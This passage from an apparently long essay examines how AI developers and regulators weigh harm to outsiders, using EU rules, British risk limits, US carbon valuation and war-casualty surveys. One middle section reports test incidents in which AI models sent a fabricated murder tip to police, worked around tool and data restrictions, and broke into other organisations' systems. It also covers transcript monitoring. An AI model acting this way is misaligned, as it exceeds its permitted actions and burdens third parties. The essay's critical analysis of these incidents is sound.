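The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further than a company policy, because developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must set measurable tiers for each serious risk, based at least partly on capabilities. They must explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must also disclose whether and how outside bodies such as governments influence that decision.

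The Code requires signatories to have a rule for accepting risk but lets them choose the criteria. It sets no maximum chance of death like the ones British safety regulators use for workers and the public. It also covers people outside the EU less fully than it appears to, because the AI Act defines a systemic risk partly by a significant impact on the EU market. A danger that fell only on people in Indonesia, for example, would fit that definition badly. Indonesians may still benefit in practice, since developers usually sell much the same model everywhere.

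### Who experts think should decide

Schuett and colleagues asked AI experts to rate 98 statements about thresholds in autumn 2024, and 166 of the 379 they invited took part. The experts disagreed most with the statement that companies alone should set thresholds (an average score of −1.43). They also disagreed with letting companies set them for now and governments later (−1.03) and, less strongly, with leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

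Respondents seem less sure about asking the people whom the risks affect. The published charts appear to list answers in order of support. If so, respondents preferred input from academics, civil society and international bodies to input from affected people. The general public came last, below even the companies. People's preferences were also the least popular basis for justifying risk thresholds, while cost-benefit analysis was among the most popular.

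These experts mostly wanted somebody to count the harm to outsiders and were less keen on letting outsiders choose. That is defensible, since few people have informed opinions about the acceptable probability of a pandemic. But an analyst can leave foreigners out of a cost-benefit analysis without anyone noticing, which is hard to do when they are taking part in the decision. The sample may also have influenced the answer, since about 61% of respondents lived in the United States, Britain or France.

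*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a newer study, supports part of this case. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts anonymously rated 24 kinds of risk and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons, a process known as the Delphi method. They judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but gave developers and governance bodies the most responsibility for dealing with the risks. The paper describes this mismatch as a source of misaligned incentives.

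Responsibility for reducing a risk is different from authority to decide how much of it is acceptable. An airline should maintain its aircraft, for example, but few people would let it choose the permitted crash rate. The Delphi result is therefore weaker evidence against company-set thresholds than the 2024 survey, whose respondents were asked about them directly.

Its risk estimates are more troubling. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years above 10% if organisations carry on as they are. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average was 21.5%. A financial loss of more than $100 billion also counted as a catastrophe, and one very bad cyberattack might cause that, so these are not probabilities of mass death. The estimates are averages of personal opinion, but if they are anywhere near right, developers and governments are tolerating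 a level of risk that no framework states openly. Competition between developers and between states tied for the highest severity rating, which fits the worry that companies will relax their safeguards because a rival has.

### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

Developers can put outsiders at risk when they test models as well as when they release them. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test by Anthropic, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a real, unsolved murder.

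The model's task was to think up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic's instructions barred the model from buying things, opening or logging in to accounts, giving out personal details and making destructive submissions, but they did not rule out sending forms altogether. One page was about a killing and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description of the killer.

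The police found the tip in the website's records after Anthropic told them about it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and nobody had forwarded it to them. A spam filter belonging to the police, not Anthropic, had prevented detectives from visiting a stranger because of the tip.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
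| 18 July | The model sends the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes them as criticising the company for taking two months to report it. As a complaint about reporting, that looks slightly unfair. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* confirms that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, nine days after the discovery date given in Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). For the other 72 days, nobody at the company had noticed the tip. That is a worse sign, because pressure to disclose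 mistakes only works on those a company has already found.

Anthropic's report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), groups the fake murder tip with other incidents in which its models sent sensitive forms, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data, or used link shorteners to get past limits in their tools. Some of these incidents involved American government websites. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them.

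Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", which seems right for those that are public. But the impact of a single false tip is a poor guide to the harm a testing practice can do. If a tip line receives 200 tips a month, 10 of them useful, and automated tests add another 200 that sound plausible, the share of useful tips falls from 5% to 2.5%. Detectives must then read twice as many tips to find the same 10, or filter more strictly and miss some of them. The burden falls on the police and the victims' families, who get nothing from the test.

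The company attributed most of the incidents to what it calls persistence, meaning that a model works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task, instead of stopping. That explains the restricted-data cases better than it explains the tip, since no instruction had prohibited submitting forms. The simpler explanation for the tip is that Anthropic let the model decide what counted as destructive. It could have prohibited all submissions or used copies of real websites, though either would have made the test less realistic.

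Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This protects website owners now, but a model may behave well on a mock website and badly on a real one. If testers never see the bad behaviour, customers and third parties will be the first to encounter it. Suspending access makes sense for tests that could use copies of websites instead, or until the monitoring works, but a permanent ban would be harder to justify.

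According to Stan, American officials responded that AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models. Under that requirement, Anthropic would have told the police about the tip sooner only if it had found the tip sooner.

### Looking for four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Other tests did more damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake gave the models access to the real internet.

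Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did in a test. That search missed some transcripts of tests where the model had internet access, and the company didn't find the fourth case, which dated from January, until August. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs of internet access. Claude then scanned those and found the same four cases and no others as serious.

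This is the rare-condition problem in an extreme form. If the second scan wrongly flagged just one transcript in 10,000, it would have produced 920 false alarms alongside the four real cases, for a precision of 0.4%. That would be terrible in a police search, but it would be acceptable here because a false alarm harms nobody outside the company and takes up only a reviewer's time. At half an hour each, one person could read all 920 in under twelve working weeks. When false alarms are a small burden on the developer and missed cases do serious harm to outsiders, the right threshold for raising an alarm is very low, but the developer has a reason to set it too high.

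Anthropic published the results of the wide search on 9 September, nearly three weeks before it found the Philadelphia tip. It is unclear whether the search included the tip's transcript. Even if it did, the company was looking for cases about as severe as break-ins, or worse, and it considers the tip much less severe. A severity cutoff, like a score cutoff, determines which outsiders learn that something happened to them.

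Public bodies can also run tests that harm outsiders. The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests. It exists to protect the public and has no sales to lose, so commercial pressure cannot fully explain why such tests harm outsiders.

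### Waiting alone

A developer can also be more careful than its rivals and hold back a new model until its safeguards improve. It then risks needless delay and gives up revenue.

Users can keep using the older models during such a delay, so they lose only the new model's improvements over them. Security researchers and biologists may also be harmed later if the improved safeguards block more of their legitimate requests.

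The benefit to outsiders of delaying a release depends heavily on what competitors do. Suppose a developer waits six weeks, but a rival two weeks behind it releases an equally dangerous model on schedule. The six-week delay then protects outsiders for only two weeks. Even a developer that gave outsiders' interests full weight might then have a fairly weak case for waiting alone, but a much stronger case for a rule that made every developer wait.

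### Surveillance at home and abroad

Military customers negotiate their own terms, and these negotiations make the distinction between insiders and outsiders explicit. In February 2026 the American defence department pressed Anthropic to permit any lawful use of its models. In a public statement on 26 February, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to drop restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but supported lawful foreign intelligence work. The department then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

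OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within days. In early March, after public criticism, it added wording that bars intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of American nationals and "U.S. persons", a term that covers citizens and permanent residents in American surveillance law. That wording probably does not protect a student living in Ohio on a temporary visa. Anthropic's restriction depended on where the surveillance happens, so it would seem to cover her, but neither restriction covers her parents abroad.

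Restricting surveillance more strictly at home than abroad does not have to mean that foreigners matter less. A government can arrest its own residents and use surveillance to stay in power, so domestic surveillance threatens voters' control over everything else the government does. Most states also accept that others will spy on their armies and officials. These are good reasons to treat the two differently, but much weaker reasons to allow unrestricted mass surveillance of people abroad who are neither soldiers nor officials.

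The restriction on autonomous weapons works differently, because it applies wherever the weapon is. Amodei's reason was that current models are too unreliable for the task and would endanger American troops and civilians. It also protects foreign families, whether or not anyone had them in mind.

A surveillance system makes the same kinds of mistake at home and abroad, and because real suspects are rare, most of the people it flags may well be innocent. False positives do the most harm to the people abroad whom the terms leave out. They may lose a visa or be put on a list like the one in Gaza that the Israeli officers described, whereas someone wrongly flagged at home may have a lawyer, a court and a member of Congress to complain to.

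## How regulators count outsiders: British risk limits and American cost-benefit rules

Long before they regulated AI, governments decided how much harm to outsiders was acceptable, mostly from factories, power stations and air pollution. Britain's safety regulator sets the maximum risk of death for a plant's neighbours at a tenth of the maximum for its workers. American agencies usually leave out foreigners when they weigh a new rule's costs against its benefits. The plant's neighbours don't belong to the firm, but they live in the country whose government protects them, so the two practices conflict less than they seem to.

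### The British limits

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from work in Great Britain, including risks to people who live near industrial sites. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three regions, with these yearly chances of death as the boundaries:

| Region | Worker | Member of the public | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
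| Tolerable | Between the two limits | Between the two limits | Reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

A tolerable risk is one that people will live with for some benefit, provided somebody keeps it under control. When a risk is tolerable, a firm must take any further precaution unless the cost is grossly out of proportion to the safety benefit. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million, equivalent to an average person paying £10 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000.

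A firm may have to spend much more than £1 million per death prevented. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance for inspectors of hazardous sites, compares a precaution's cost per death prevented with that figure. A firm may refuse the precaution if this cost is more than about one or two times the figure when the risk is near the bottom of the tolerable region, but only if it is at least ten times the figure when the risk is at the top.

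HSE therefore combines a cost-benefit test with a ceiling on risk. The threshold formula has no ceiling, so it permits any number of false positives if missed cases are harmful enough. HSE doesn't accept such an unlimited trade-off for deaths, because it assumes that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection.

HSE calls its numbers guidelines and concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. But the gap between the limits for workers and neighbours can still influence decisions about lower risks, because the required spending rises as a risk gets closer to its limit. A risk of 1 in 10,000 is at the limit for a neighbour but below it for a worker. HSE leaves to judgement how the required spending rises between the bottom and top of each range. If it rises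 by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in risk, the firm must spend up to £10 million to prevent a neighbour's death and about £4.6 million to prevent a worker's, so outsiders would count for roughly twice as much as workers at that level of risk.

### Why the public gets more protection

The limits come from HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). HSE explains that its radiation limits are stricter for the public because workers know about the risks they run and have some choice about them, while the public cannot choose whether to be exposed and includes people who are especially vulnerable. It applies the same reasons to the risk of death.

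HSE chose the numbers by comparison and judgement. A yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. HSE thought the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter, and noted that 1 in 10,000 was also the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It gave no calculation to support the factor of ten. Michael Barnes, who led a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear station at Hinkley Point, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE kept its general limit but adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations.

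These reasons also apply to many people whom AI systems wrongly flag. Someone whose custody photograph is in the British police database cannot opt out of 25,000 searches a month. The reasons apply regardless of nationality, since a foreigner usually has even less choice than a neighbour. But HSE's examples all concern people exposed to British workplaces, so its limits are not evidence that Britain gives people abroad extra protection.

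HSE also wrote that judging whether a risk is tolerable is for the people who bear it, not for experts alone. The AI experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed seemed much less keen on asking affected people about thresholds.

When HSE assesses individual risk, it considers a hypothetical person at greatest risk instead of the average person. HSE's figures are for deaths, so applying this approach to error rates is an analogy, but it could change which threshold a regulator allows. In the National Physical Laboratory's tests of police face searches, a threshold of 0.80 gave a false candidate in 2.7% of searches for people not in the database, and in 9.9% of such searches for Black women. A regulator that capped the average rate at 3% would allow police to use 0.80, but if it applied the same cap to the worst-affected group, they would have to raise the threshold to about 0.85, where the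 rate for Black women was 1.2%.

A limit on individual risk gives little protection when the harm is spread thinly over very many people. In the earlier example, a released model causes an attack that kills 10,000 people once a century. That is 100 expected deaths a year, or about 1 in 80 million for each of the world's 8 billion people, which is far inside the broadly acceptable region. HSE has a separate test for disasters, under which an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above once in 5,000 years. The model's attacks are fifty times as frequent as that, so it would fail the test even if each attack killed only 50 people. HSE warns that the figure applies directly only to major industrial sites, but a regulator of AI models would also need some limit on how often disasters may happen.

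### Precautions that move the risk to someone else

Some safety measures protect one group but endanger another. Storing a hazardous substance in drums instead of in bulk makes an accident at a chemical plant less dangerous for neighbours, but adds risk for the workers who have to change the drums. HSE requires the firm to subtract the added risk from the benefit. If the drums prevent 0.02 expected deaths a year among neighbours and add 0.005 among workers, the firm can claim a benefit of 0.015. Inspectors also assess the risks to workers and to everyone else separately, so a net benefit does not make an intolerable risk to either group acceptable.

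A police force that lowers its face-matching threshold also moves risk from potential victims of crime to the people in its photograph database. Under a rule like HSE's, the force would have to estimate the added risk and subtract it from the benefit it claims.

The duty covers only risks that the firm controls. HSE gives the example of a railway that raises its fares, which leads some passengers to travel by car, a more dangerous option. The railway need not count the resulting road deaths because it cannot control or predict how people will travel, although the government may want to consider those deaths. An AI developer that delays a model is in much the same position if some users switch to a competitor's riskier model.

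### The American price of carbon

In the United States, agencies estimate the costs and benefits of major rules under guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office. In Circular A-4, issued in 2003, OMB told agencies to focus on costs and benefits to Americans and to report any effects abroad separately. Dana (2010) notes in *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements* that a 1979 order from the Carter administration had seemed to require agencies to consider effects abroad, but that they largely ignored it.

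Climate change made the domestic focus much harder to defend, because most of the damage from American emissions happens elsewhere. The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Agencies began using it after a 2008 federal court ruling on fuel efficiency standards. The court had found it arbitrary to treat the benefit of lower emissions as zero, as Rowell (2015) explains in *Foreign Impacts and Climate Change*. In 2009 the Obama administration set up a working group to produce a common figure, which chose to count damage worldwide.

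The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) gives the values up to 2023:

| Year | Whose damage counts | Dollars per ton | Yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Everyone's | 50 | 2.5% |
| 2019, following a 2017 order | Americans' | 1 to 8 | 7% to 3% |
| 2021 | Everyone's | 89 | 2.5% |
| 2023 | Everyone's | 140 to 380 | 2.5% to 1.5% |

All the worldwide figures are for emissions in 2030, but they are in different years' prices. The discount rate is how much less a future loss counts for each year of delay. At 3%, damage of $1,000 in fifty years counts as $228 today, while at 7% it counts as $34. The fall from $50 to between $1 and $8 therefore reflects both the exclusion of harm to foreigners and a higher discount rate.

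We can separate the two using Rowell's figures. The working group estimated that 7% to 23% of the damage would fall within the United States. Its central worldwide estimate was $37 a ton in 2014 dollars, so the domestic part was about $3 to $9 at the same discount rate. Excluding foreigners therefore removes 77% to 93% of the damage from the estimate.

OMB revised Circular A-4 in November 2023. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023) reports that the new text kept a global point of view "in some cases". OMB also recommended worldwide values for greenhouse gases. Little more than a year later, the next administration rescinded the revision by executive order and restored the 2003 text (Kenkel 2025).

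In May 2025 OMB went further for greenhouse gases. In memorandum M-25-27, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) told agencies to consider emissions only where a statute plainly requires it, and to limit the analysis to domestic effects unless the law requires more. He also told them not to put a dollar value on the damage, even when they have to quantify emissions, and expected the cases in which they would still need one to be "few to none".

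Clark's reason is that the estimates are too uncertain and would mislead the public. They are uncertain, as the rise from $89 to as much as $380 in two years shows. But a rule's costs still appear in dollars, so an official comparing costs with benefits may well treat the missing damage as zero, which is lower than any of these estimates. The memorandum therefore removes the $3 to $9 of damage to Americans from the comparison, as well as the damage to foreigners.

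### How the excluded damage changes the best standard

Suppose an agency is deciding how far an industry must cut its emissions. The first ton costs almost nothing to avoid, and each further million tons raises the cost of avoiding the next ton by $1. The agency should tighten the standard until avoiding one more ton would cost as much as the damage that ton would do. The best cut is therefore 37 million tons if the agency counts damage to everyone, at $37 a ton, but only 6 million tons if it counts just the damage to Americans, at $6 a ton.

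| Result, in millions of dollars | Standard set at $6 | Standard set at $37 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to Americans | 18 | 685 |
| Damage to Americans avoided | 36 | 222 |
| Damage to foreigners avoided | 186 | 1,147 |
| Net gain to Americans | 18 | −463 |
| Net gain worldwide | 204 | 685 |

The stricter standard does much more good in total, but it leaves Americans worse off unless other countries respond. The domestic standard is best for a government that gives no weight to foreigners.

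Rowell applies the domestic share to limits on power-plant emissions that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed in 2014. The EPA expected the limits to cost $7.3 billion and to bring worldwide climate benefits of $30 billion. The American share of those benefits would be only $2 billion to $7 billion, so Rowell concludes that the rule would fail a domestic test. But that comparison leaves out the thousands of premature deaths a year that the EPA expected cleaner air to prevent in the United States. A domestic analysis would count that benefit, so the rule could still have passed.

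### Different prices for the same foreign life

Climate policy is only one of the areas in which the American government puts a value on foreign lives, usually without saying so. Rowell and Wexler (2014), in *Valuing Foreign Lives*, looked for the principle behind these values. Rowell (2015), in *Conclusions on the Symposium on Foreign Life Valuation*, summarises what they found:

| Context | Value of a foreign life compared with an American one |
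|---|---|
| Most domestic regulation | Zero |
| Disaster aid and damages in civil lawsuits | Somewhere in between |
| Foreign combatants wounded in American operations | Equal |

They found no principle to explain the pattern, and often struggled to work out what the practice was. Officials in one area seemed unaware of what those in another were doing. It is particularly odd that a wounded enemy fighter can count for more than a civilian in Toronto who breathes American pollution, although a duty to treat the wounded differs from a decision about how much to spend on preventing harm.

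Rowell points out that even within environmental regulation, the EPA's analysis values the same Canadian's death at about $4.7 million if American carbon dioxide causes it, but at nothing if American ozone does.

That figure comes from the climate models behind the worldwide carbon price. Two of the three models valued deaths according to average income in the victim's country or region, which put the value of an Indian life at about $90,000. American agencies at the time valued an American life at about $9 million. In effect, the worldwide price gave Canadians an outsider weight of about a half and Indians about a hundredth.

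Economists justify the income adjustment by pointing out that poorer people spend less on their own safety. But Masur observes in *The Intractable Normative Complexities of Valuing Foreign Lives* that most agencies use a single value for every American. The EPA does not count a death in Mississippi for less than one in Massachusetts, so income cannot fully explain why it counts a death in India for a hundredth as much. A deployer that says it counts harm worldwide may likewise be giving harm abroad a weight far below 1.

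### Asking Americans what foreign lives are worth

Rowell and Wexler propose that agencies should, by default, value foreign lives at whatever Americans are willing to pay to protect them. Rowell distinguishes scope, which is where the effects happen, from standing, which is whose preferences determine their value. Under this proposal, a death in Bangladesh would count, but its value would depend on how much Americans were willing to pay to prevent it.

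Dana had argued for something similar in 2010. Cost-benefit analysis counts whatever people will pay for, including fancy sneakers and enormous cars, whether or not they ought to want it. If Americans would pay to stop foreign cities from flooding, it is inconsistent to leave that out. In his online surveys, Americans appeared to value foreign and American lives equally. He notes that this does not prove they would pay the same amount for both. The result still makes a value of zero very hard to defend, although it is easier to give a generous answer in a survey than to pay.

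I think measurement is the proposal's main weakness. The United States has about 340 million residents, so if each would pay just under three cents to prevent one foreign death, the total would be $9 million, the value of an American life. At half a cent each, it would be $1.7 million. No survey can reliably distinguish between those two answers, and many rules would depend on which one was used.

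The proposal also makes protection depend on Americans' sympathy, which may be weakest for victims they never hear about. A person wrongly flagged in a distant country would count only to the extent that Americans cared about them. Still, the method would be better than valuing harm to foreigners at zero without examining that choice, and an agency could use it to answer the charge that it is spending Americans' money on something they do not want.

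### Masur's objections

Masur doubts that any consistent value for foreigners will work. Even an agency that cared equally about everyone in the world would not necessarily do the most good by valuing them equally. No country can stop climate change alone, so the best American rule is the one most likely to persuade China and India to act. Valuing their citizens equally might show good faith, but valuing them at zero might persuade their governments to join a treaty to protect their own people. The right value would therefore depend on the negotiation.

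Masur argues that in war a government can reasonably treat civilians differently from combatants, and may weigh harm differently in a defensive war than in a war of choice. He concludes that officials may have to set the value case by case, and thinks that publishing it could weaken the country's bargaining position. But keeping only the embarrassing values secret won't work for long, because foreign governments will assume that an undisclosed value is low.

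The argument about negotiation is weaker than it appears, because a government can decide how much foreign lives matter and then separately decide what to announce to get a treaty. It has to make the first decision to know which treaty to aim for. Masur's objection is a good reason not to put one fixed number into every rule, but it doesn't justify having no view. Rowell replies that secrecy may sometimes be useful, but that there is no reason to expect agencies to use it in the right places if each chooses it haphazardly. She accepts that institutions may have sensible reasons to use different values, as long as somebody has thought about them.

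The British police and the Israeli army have both kept thresholds or targeting rules secret. Masur's reasoning about silence suggests that outsiders will assume the worst about such settings. However, a police force could have an innocent reason for secrecy, such as making its system harder to evade.

### Reciprocity and the democratic mandate

The main non-altruistic argument for counting foreign harm is reciprocity. If the United States counts the damage its emissions do abroad, other countries may count the damage theirs do in America. The Congressional Research Service adds that harm abroad can affect Americans more directly, so a figure limited to damage within the United States may understate even the harm to Americans.

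In the emissions example, moving from the domestic standard to the worldwide one leaves Americans $481 million worse off. Each ton that other countries cut saves Americans $6, so for reciprocity to make up that loss, those countries would have to cut about 80 million extra tons in response, or 2.6 tons for each extra ton that Americans cut.

That is demanding but not absurd. The United States produces roughly an eighth of the world's carbon dioxide, so if every other country matched its cuts in proportion, they would cut about seven tons for each American ton. The policy's benefits would cover its costs if countries producing around two fifths of the remaining emissions did the same. However, cuts count only if those countries would not have made them anyway, and nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise.

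In *Advice on Guidance*, his peer review of the 2023 draft, the economist Glenn Blomquist accepted that a worldwide value could make an international agreement more likely. But because negotiation and compliance are uncertain, he wanted the main analysis to cover benefits and costs to American citizens and residents. Viscusi, another reviewer, recommended that agencies report domestic benefits whenever they report worldwide ones. That seems right whichever figure one prefers, because it shows who bears the costs and who receives the benefits.

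The argument from democratic mandate is that American agencies work for Americans, who elect the government and pay for its rules. The stricter standard in the example imposes $685 million of costs on them for $222 million of benefits, so an official who chose it would arguably be spending their money on other people without asking them. Rowell makes a narrower, legal argument. An agency has only the powers a statute gives it, and the working group simply asserted that the law generally allowed a worldwide figure. Rowell thinks agencies should have checked each statute before using that figure.

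The legal point is strong, but it also means that an agency has no mandate to ignore harm abroad when Congress tells it to consider that harm, and Clark's memorandum allows for that case. The broader argument doesn't show that foreigners should count for nothing. Voters elected the administrations that adopted the worldwide figure as well as those that dropped it, and Dana's surveys suggest that many voters do care about people abroad. A mandate gives elected officials the authority to choose a weight, but it doesn't settle which weight they should choose or whether a low one is morally defensible.

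### An AI rule under the 2003 Circular

We have to infer what the restored Circular would mean for AI from its text and from how agencies have treated pollution. Suppose an agency considers requiring developers to add safeguards before they release a model. As in the earlier example, the unprotected model would cause 100 expected deaths a year, 4 of them in the United States. At $9 million per life, preventing all 100 deaths is worth $900 million worldwide but only $36 million to Americans. If the safeguards cost American companies and users $300 million a year, the rule passes easily when the agency counts benefits worldwide but fails badly when it counts only benefits to Americans.

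The domestic focus would matter less if the danger to Americans were large enough to justify the rule alone, as it might be for a model that could help start a pandemic. It would matter most for systems that Americans run but that mostly harm foreigners. Suppose a rule sets how likely fraud must be before a bank's software blocks a payment to someone abroad. A wrongly blocked payment does four times as much harm as a missed fraud, nine tenths of that harm falls on foreign recipients, and Americans bear all the losses from missed fraud. An agency that counts everyone would set the threshold at a 0.80 probability of fraud. An agency that counts only Americans would set it at 0.29, and the bank would block many more honest payments.

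A domestic analysis also leaves out costs to foreigners. If the agency regulates AI systems that foreign companies sell in the United States, it counts higher prices for American customers but not the companies' lost profits. The analysis can therefore make a rule too strict when foreigners bear the costs, just as it makes a rule too weak when they benefit.

Reciprocity may be easier to achieve for advanced AI than for carbon, because only a few countries have frontier developers and each of those countries can harm the others. It does much less for people in countries that have no such developers and nothing to bargain with.

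The Circular covers regulations, so it doesn't govern how an army chooses targets or how a company sets its own release threshold. The 2025 ban on dollar values covers only greenhouse gases, so an agency writing an AI rule could still estimate the harm abroad and report it separately, as the 2003 text provides. In the safeguards example, the agency would report $36 million in benefits for Americans and $864 million for everyone else.

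## Experiments on how people weigh distant victims

Respondents in Dana's surveys gave up nothing by answering generously. Other researchers have made people choose between the interests of foreigners and something else they care about, such as their own soldiers, a military target or money for a compatriot. The outsider weight implied by these choices ranges from below 0.025 to about 0.6, depending on the question.

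### American soldiers and Afghan villagers

In August 2014, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave a large, representative sample of Americans an invented news story about Afghanistan. In the story, the United States had found a Taliban target in a village and was considering two ways to attack it. Each person was randomly assigned a version of the story, and each version changed one detail, so the researchers could attribute any difference in the answers to that detail.

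In one experiment, respondents chose between two ways of attacking a chemical weapons laboratory. Artillery would kill 200 Afghan civilians without putting American troops at risk, while a house-to-house assault would kill American soldiers but no civilians. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Use of force*, 50.5% of respondents preferred the assault when it would kill 5 Americans. When it would kill 50, nearly three quarters preferred the artillery.

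If we assume that only the deaths mattered to respondents, these choices put limits on the weight each one gave an Afghan civilian relative to an American soldier. Someone who would kill 200 civilians to save 5 soldiers gives each civilian a weight below 5/200, or 0.025. Someone who would do it to save 50 soldiers but not to save 5 gives a weight between 0.025 and 0.25. On these figures, about half of Americans gave a weight below 0.025, about a quarter gave one between 0.025 and 0.25, and the rest gave more. We can't tell how many gave civilians full weight, because a respondent with a weight of 0.3 would also have chosen the assault both times.

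*Not Just a War Theory*, the full article on these experiments, concludes that most Americans will risk soldiers' deaths to avert a larger number of civilian deaths. That reading is generous, because only a bare majority were willing to do so when the ratio of civilian to soldier deaths was 40 to 1, and only about a quarter when it was 4 to 1.

People may feel a special obligation to troops their own government sent into danger, so comparing soldiers with villagers does not isolate the effect of nationality. *Weighing Lives in War* avoids this problem by comparing civilians with civilians, again in a fictional American operation in Afghanistan. Americans were still significantly more willing to accept collateral deaths when the victims would be foreign.

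Sagan and Valentino's other two experiments tested the trade-off between civilian deaths and the chance of destroying the target. In both, a small strike had a 45% chance of success and a large one 90%. The last column shows the extra deaths divided by the extra chance of success.

| Target | Civilians killed by small strike | Civilians killed by large strike | Extra deaths per additional success |
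|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting of Taliban leaders | 20 | 200 | 400 |
| Chemical weapons facility | 20 | 500 | 1,067 |

Respondents paid some attention to what the deaths would achieve. Support for the large strike on the meeting was more than 20% lower when the story described the leaders as low-ranking and said killing them would have little effect on the war, but 44% still chose it. At the chemical weapons facility, nearly two thirds chose the large strike even when it would deliberately hit civilian homes to send other villages a message. Support was higher when the story described the villagers as Taliban supporters.

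A low outsider weight alone can't easily explain the choice made by the 44%. At a weight of 0.025, 400 civilian deaths count as much as the deaths of 10 American soldiers, which is a large loss to accept for a success that barely matters. Many of these respondents may simply have preferred a 90% chance to a 45% chance.

### The prominence effect

The psychologist Paul Slovic described a pattern in 1975 that fits this behaviour. He first had people adjust two options until they thought them equally good. One option was better on the attribute they considered more important, and the other made up for it on a less important attribute. Later he had them choose between the two. Their choices should have split about evenly, but most people picked the option that was better on the more important attribute. This is called the prominence effect. When people choose, they rely on whichever attribute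 is easiest to defend, and give the others less weight than they do when adjusting options to be equally good.

Slovic later applied the idea to foreign policy. A leader may sincerely care about foreign civilians and still choose national security whenever the two conflict, because nobody will criticise a decision made for the sake of security.

The laboratory tests of British police face searches can illustrate how this would affect a threshold. In 1,000 searches for people in the database and 1,000 for people who are not in it, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 finds 5 more of the right people and produces 104 more searches with a false candidate. A police chief who thinks a missed match is ten times as bad as a false candidate should keep the threshold at 0.80, since 5 extra matches would justify only 50 more false candidates. But when choosing directly between the two settings,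 the same chief may well pick 0.75, because catching suspects is the prominent aim. That choice implies that a missed match is at least 21 times as bad as a false candidate.

An implied cost ratio can therefore make the deployer seem to care less about the people it wrongly flags than it actually does. An easy safeguard is to agree on the cost ratio first and calculate the threshold from it. A chief who then wants to override the result has to argue for a different ratio.

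Prominence cannot fully explain the Afghan results. If respondents had looked only at which option protected American troops, they would have chosen artillery just as often to save 5 soldiers as to save 50. About a quarter of them seem to have cared how many soldiers would be saved.

### Who accepts more civilian deaths

In *Inconstant Care*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2023) studied how people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel choose between protecting their own soldiers and protecting foreign civilians. They tested three explanations for why some people would rather shift the danger onto civilians: self-interest, a belief that soldiers have not consented to risk their lives, and nationalism. Nationalism and the belief about consent explained differences between individuals. Israelis were significantly more likely than Americans or Britons to put their own forces first,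 and they were also more nationalist and less inclined to think that soldiers consent to the risk. Their doubt about consent is reasonable, because Israel conscripts its soldiers while the other two countries rely on volunteers.

Lack of consent is a reasonable ground for protecting someone, and Britain's safety regulator uses it to justify stricter limits for a plant's neighbours than for its workers. But Afghan villagers haven't consented either, so a conscript's lack of choice can make his claim as strong as a villager's, but it doesn't explain why 200 villagers should count for less than 5 soldiers.

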